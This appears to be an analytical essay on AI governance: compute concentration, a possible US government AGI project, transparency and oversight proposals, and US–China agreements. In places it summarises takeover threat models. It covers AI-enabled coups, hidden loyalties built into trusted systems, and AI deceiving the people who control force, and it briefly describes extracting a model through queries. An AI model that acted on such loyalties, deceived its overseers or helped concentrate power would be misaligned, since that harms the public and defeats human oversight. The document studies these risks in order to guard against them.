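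Kokotajlo also wanted companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. This would be the best check on a safety case, but also the riskiest of his proposals. If one in a thousand worked for a foreign government, that government would have about ten people using the model. They could record its answers and train another model to imitate it. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. According to Nevo, there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights. A company could limit queries or admit fewer researchers, but either would make the check less thorough.

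*Beyond the Binary* (2026) considers when companies should let anyone download a model's weights. It recommends basing the decision on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, with different levels of openness for different models. It found no common standard for these decisions. This approach could widen access to less dangerous models, but a newly developed AGI would be a poor candidate for release.

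### Full research transparency

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would require much more openness than Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals. Almost anything an AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, would be open to everyone, and outsiders could run the same experiments. The weights would stay secure, even from the researchers.

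A METR employee argued in Planned Obsolescence that full transparency would let outsiders look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about. When METR prepared its report, it had to justify each question by linking it to a specific risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. With full transparency, competitors' researchers, who have the expertise and a strong incentive, could also spot a company breaking the rules. It would also be harder to train an AI system to be secretly loyal to its developer.

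Full transparency would disclose the information Bostrom thought most likely to tighten the race. Plan A relies on a treaty to slow the race, so a company that adopted full transparency on its own would give competitors its methods without that protection. Even under a treaty, companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR employee expected governments to settle for a more limited system of independent audits, and thought that evaluators working inside the companies could make it much stronger.

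## When one state or firm controls vast computing capacity

A developer can do more with a powerful secret model if it also controls more chips than anyone else. It could run more copies of the model and train successors sooner, and if it owned the chips, it could refuse to rent any to its rivals. Concentration of compute can also be a problem without secrecy, since a company could publish everything it does and still hold most of the world's compute.

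### Four kinds of control

When people say that a company has a million AI chips, they may mean any of four things:

- It owns the chips and can sell them or choose who rents them.
- It operates the data centre, so it runs the machines from day to day and can switch them off.
- It has access to the chips and decides which models to train or run on them.
- It can cut others off, by denying them new chips or ending their use of rented ones.

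Several parties often share control of one site. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The price is up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic can decide what to train there, but it depends on a competitor to renew the lease. OpenAI's access is even more indirect when Microsoft's cloud customers use its models, because OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines.

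A government can cut others off from computing capacity without owning any chips. In January 2026 the United States began to consider, case by case, licences to sell China chips that perform no better than Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, but officials can also refuse the licences. Taiwan's government has similar power over the chips that TSMC makes, although using it would badly damage Taiwan's own economy.

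Export controls limit the compute Chinese companies can own much more than the compute they can use. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent compute in other countries, subject to checks against sanctions lists and restrictions on how they use it.

### Who holds the world's compute

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its holding at the end of 2025 at about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in chips that Google designed itself. Manufacturers had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so Google's share was:

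5 million ÷ 20 million = 25%

Some of these chips were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, Google had about 4 million in operation out of 16 million, which is also 25%.

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5% between them, less than any one of the largest American owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would raise the Chinese share to 8 or 9% using Epoch's middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

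The distribution of compute by user differs from the distribution by owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, while Google rents out much of its compute to other companies and also uses some to run services such as search. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The shares in the last column assume 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

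| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Google therefore had by far the most chips, but its AI laboratory may have used fewer than OpenAI did. The five developers together used about 38% of the world's compute. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI.

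The United States hosts a much larger share of AI compute than any company owns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Most of the American share belongs to private companies, but American law applies to all of it.

All the ownership figures are almost a year old. The computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, Google will need about 15 million H100-equivalents to keep its 25%. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic also planned to buy many of these chips, so the shipments do not show how much Google's own stock grew.

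Use of computing capacity may become more concentrated. In an Epoch scenario, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's stock only triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80% within five years. The money required may prevent this, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. If earlier trends continue, few companies or governments could afford the leading AI supercomputer of 2030. It would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

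### From compute to AI labour and faster research

The argument that compute could give its holder power over everyone else has four steps. First, the holder uses its chips to run AI systems that do the work of skilled people. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI worker as good as a human engineer needs ten H100-equivalents. A developer with one million could run 100,000 such workers day and night, while a competitor with a tenth of the chips could run 10,000.

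This assumes that AI systems can do whole jobs and that the developer has spare chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. A chip running an AI researcher can't be used at the same time to earn money or train a new model.

Next, the AI workers speed up AI research itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that even a tenfold speed-up could fit ten years of AI development into one, and that the process might then move too fast for people to understand or supervise.

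A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do nearly all of the work faster. If AI does a fraction s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the work 100 times as fast, research speeds up only 4.8 times. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do about 91% of the work at that speed. The remaining work may include waiting for experiments to run. A developer with more chips can run more experiments at once, so this bottleneck limits the largest holders of compute least.

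The argument also depends on progress not getting harder too quickly. Suppose AI research takes 12 months to double a system's ability, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. In principle, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, the fifth takes more than two years. Experts disagree about whether automating AI research would quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, according to a literature review in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*.

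### From faster research to power over others

The leader must then pull away from its rivals. Suppose it automates its research six months before the nearest rival does and then works ten times as fast. When the rival automates its own research, the leader has made 60 months of ordinary progress beyond that point. If the rival also works ten times as fast, it will take another six months to reach the position the leader holds now. The leader is still only six months ahead, but the difference in ability during those months is ten times as great. The length of the lead therefore matters less than what the leader can do before the rival catches up.

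A rival that can steal, copy or buy the leader's methods will catch up sooner. DeepSeek's openly available models are not far behind the leading American ones, as Epoch AI notes, although Chinese companies have a small share of the world's compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developers achieved this partly by choosing the training data carefully. Benchmarks measure only some abilities, but a large advantage in chips has not yet produced an equally large advantage in results.

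In the last step, the leader turns its technical advantage into economic, military or political power. Economic power is the easiest to observe. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion while it relied largely on chips rented from other companies. But it was also reportedly doubling its spending on compute to about $6 billion a quarter. A company that depends on suppliers and landlords is in a much weaker position than one that controls everything it needs.

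To gain military power, the leading state or firm would have to turn its research into working weapons before others respond. AI might make cyberattacks more effective within days, but missiles and drones need factories and testing. A rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten retaliation unless the new technology could destroy or disable all of them, and it would be extremely risky to assume that it could.

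*AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) gives the most detailed account of how AI could be used to seize political power. People who seize power normally need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI systems could do the same work without refusing. The report identified three dangers: leaders could make AI workforces loyal to themselves, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, and a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup. Exclusive access depends most directly on compute, because others cannot match an ability if they lack the chips to run it.

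Nobody has carried out a coup using AI. The plotters would need AI that could control physical force, or persuade or deceive the people who control it. Courts, legislators and rival companies might also have capable AI of their own. The danger is greatest if the leading state or firm acts while these groups still rely on much weaker systems or do not know what it has built.

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence about a 24% chance. At 90% for each step, the result is about 66%. Small disagreements about the steps can therefore lead to very different estimates of the danger.

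A simpler form of power is cutting others off from computing power, which the US government already does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Export controls also restrict Huawei's access to the memory and machinery it needs to catch up. But a government that cuts others off too often gives them a strong reason to stop depending on it. When official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing power.

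### Arguments for one government project

Several companies and their landlords now share most American compute. A government could instead put the country's most advanced AI work into one project under its own control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the United States might not have to nationalise the companies to do this. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct supplies of essential goods and require firms to accept defence contracts. The government could make large private training runs impossible by taking up enough chips. Lawyers disagree about whether the act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

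Security is the strongest argument for centralising. RAND researchers found that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights without government help. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of losing their best model to such a state, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 83%, compared with 30% for a single project with the same risk as each company. But this comparison overstates the single project's advantage. That project would hold the best methods of all five companies, so one spy could take more, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos despite military security.

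A single project could also end the race among American companies. A company that pauses to examine a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't. The head of a government project could pause work without helping a domestic competitor. But a project set up to beat China might be very hard to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that the project's leaders keep the option of giving up the race if they find strong evidence that they cannot build AGI safely.

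### Arguments against one government project

If one project controls all the most advanced models, nobody outside it has a comparable system for testing its claims or resisting its leaders. Competing companies can at least hire each other's employees, examine each other's products and complain to the government. A government-owned project removes these checks and gives the government a reason to defend it. All three dangers described in *AI-Enabled Coups* become harder to detect if the people responsible for preventing abuse also run the project.

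A centralised project could also provoke rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors described a balance they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI. Sabotage could range from hacking to physical attacks on data centres. They argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be impossible to hide and would invite this response. Several private companies could provoke sabotage too, but a foreign government might more readily treat their work as commercial.

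Katzke and Futerman (2025) made a broader version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, concluding that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid it. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but a rival that believes this has strong reason to attack before it loses. They also warned that people could lose control of a system built in a hurry, and that a government that did control it could overpower its own country's democratic institutions.

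They described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer restraint if it could trust the other to show restraint too. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4 points, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

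4q > 3q + (1 − q)

This is true when q is above 50%, so better ways to check what the rival is doing could be enough to prevent a race. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, racing would always be the better choice, however much the countries trusted each other. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that winning the race would also be dangerous for them, and a president who expects to control the technology may not believe this.

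### How likely is a US government project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to make research on AI methods ten times as fast. They assumed that somebody in the United States would build such a system first, by 2035.

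A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training would start and stop and also acquired the finished model for its own use. A law that let officials halt a dangerous training run at a company would not be enough by itself.

Before the workshop, the organisers collected 35 earlier American innovations as a guide. Government-led projects had produced 78% of the examples they classed as megaprojects but only 23% of past developments in AI. Participants made estimates, discussed them and then revised them, without having to agree. The average of their median estimates was 34%, which they divided among five forms of project:

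| Form of government-led project | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| The government leads a group of laboratories | 14% |
| It hires one private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| It nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
| It legally compels a company to build the system | 3% |

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project if it happened. Combining this with the estimated chance of such a project happening gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control.

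With only eleven participants, changing a single estimate from 34% to 90% would raise the average by five points. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, while the forecast for a similar question on the website Metaculus was 13%. The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The workshop is a good reason to prepare for a government project, but it does not show that one is likely.

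### What the government has actually done

The American government has talked about a national AI effort but has done much less to centralise AI development. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order in which he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. The mission does not give the government control over private companies' models.

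*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy announced $159 million for a second phase of Genesis Mission projects on 8 October 2026. This was one round of awards and only part of the mission's budget. The $159 million would cover about four days of Anthropic's rent for its share of the Colossus sites, at the highest price the company may pay.

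A few days earlier, Trump had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates the government's work on AI. It will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks repeated in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

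Clayton's group includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says its charter requires it to review AI risks and how companies report incidents to the government, and to recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing legal powers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in mid-October that the Force had told AI companies to report incidents. Given the 120-day deadline, the Force's own report should be ready in February 2027.

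The Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force coordinates the department's investigations and lawsuits involving AI, including cases of foreign misuse. It also advises on laws that would support the industry without "burdensome regulation".

*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that in early December the companies that had signed the White House Accord agreed to create their internal control teams by the end of the year. None of these measures lets the government decide when a company starts or stops training a model, so none would count as a government-led project under the workshop's definition.

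### Gibbons on the Manhattan Project analogy

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons objects to this framing because she thinks the government needs time and space to deal with the many dangers of advanced AI.

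She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the heads of AI companies can make decisions that may eventually harm millions. In both cases, she writes, people have good reason to worry about giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch.

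A nuclear weapon, which no one has ever released to the public, can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of a president's order. Companies, by contrast, release AI models for the public to use and improve, and Gibbons expects most of the harm to come later, from people who use them to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons.

A government running a centralised project could reduce the danger of misuse by keeping its models from the public, but it would move the most important decisions from a handful of chief executives to one president. Supporters of the Manhattan Project analogy would therefore reproduce the concentration of authority that Gibbons considers the most worrying part of nuclear policy.

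### Reporting compute

Governments could require companies to say how much compute they control and what they plan to do with it. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order imposed a similar requirement. Developers had to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it never required companies to run any particular test or report any particular ability.

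She proposes that teams in a government project report at regular intervals, whenever they find a dangerous ability, and whenever they increase "effective compute", which accounts for better methods as well as computing power, by a set amount. In 2025 OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, these rules would have required six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

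The main objection to reporting computing capacity is that capacity becomes a poorer guide to ability as methods improve. A report on ownership can also miss the company renting the chips, so governments would need reports from both owners and renters. These reports would still help show whether one holder was pulling far ahead of the others.

### Dividing control

Another remedy is to prevent anyone from controlling every part of the process. A legislature could stop one company from buying too large a share of the chips, or require owners to rent some of them to competitors. Davidson and his co-authors wanted several independent groups to have access to powerful AI, so that no small group alone would have abilities useful in a coup. In a government project, officials could require two separate authorities to approve a new training run.

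Renting out computing capacity already divides control to some extent, since an owner such as Google or Microsoft could refuse to let a tenant use its chips for something dangerous. But the owner could also use this power to weaken a competitor. The main objection to dividing control is that every additional developer intensifies the race and gives thieves another target. A government can partly avoid this problem by letting several groups inspect and use one well-protected model without giving each a copy of the weights.

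### Outside oversight

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a centralised US AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should pursue one. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model or giving it wider permissions. Congress took a similar approach in 1946, when it gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission.

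The board would need information from people who do not depend on the project's success. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a special audit team, and a risk monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Staff could also dispute a safety decision through a representative who kept their names secret. For urgent dangers, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

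A president might appoint loyal board members, dismiss critical ones or ignore the board. A law could give members fixed terms and require the project to stop if they withheld approval, but somebody would still have to enforce the law. The board would have more power if the project needed its approval to receive money or electricity, because continuing without approval would then require operators and suppliers outside the project to break the law too.

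### International agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 82% of the world's AI compute, counted by location. Few other technologies are so dangerous and so dependent on two countries. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project work from the start on ways to verify limits on AI, including controls built into the chips. The recommendations also include a division that tracks other countries' progress and plans for crises, such as a theft of model weights or a threat of military attack.

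The main objection is that a country might sign the agreement but train a model on hidden chips, which would matter most if the agreed limits were very low. China may also refuse an agreement that preserves the current balance, in which the United States has about seven times as much compute.

Politics is also an obstacle. Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, according to iDNES.cz, but on 29 September 2026 Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology. Clayton argues that being first would help the United States deal with the risks. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, each country will increase the danger to the other by trying to make itself safer.
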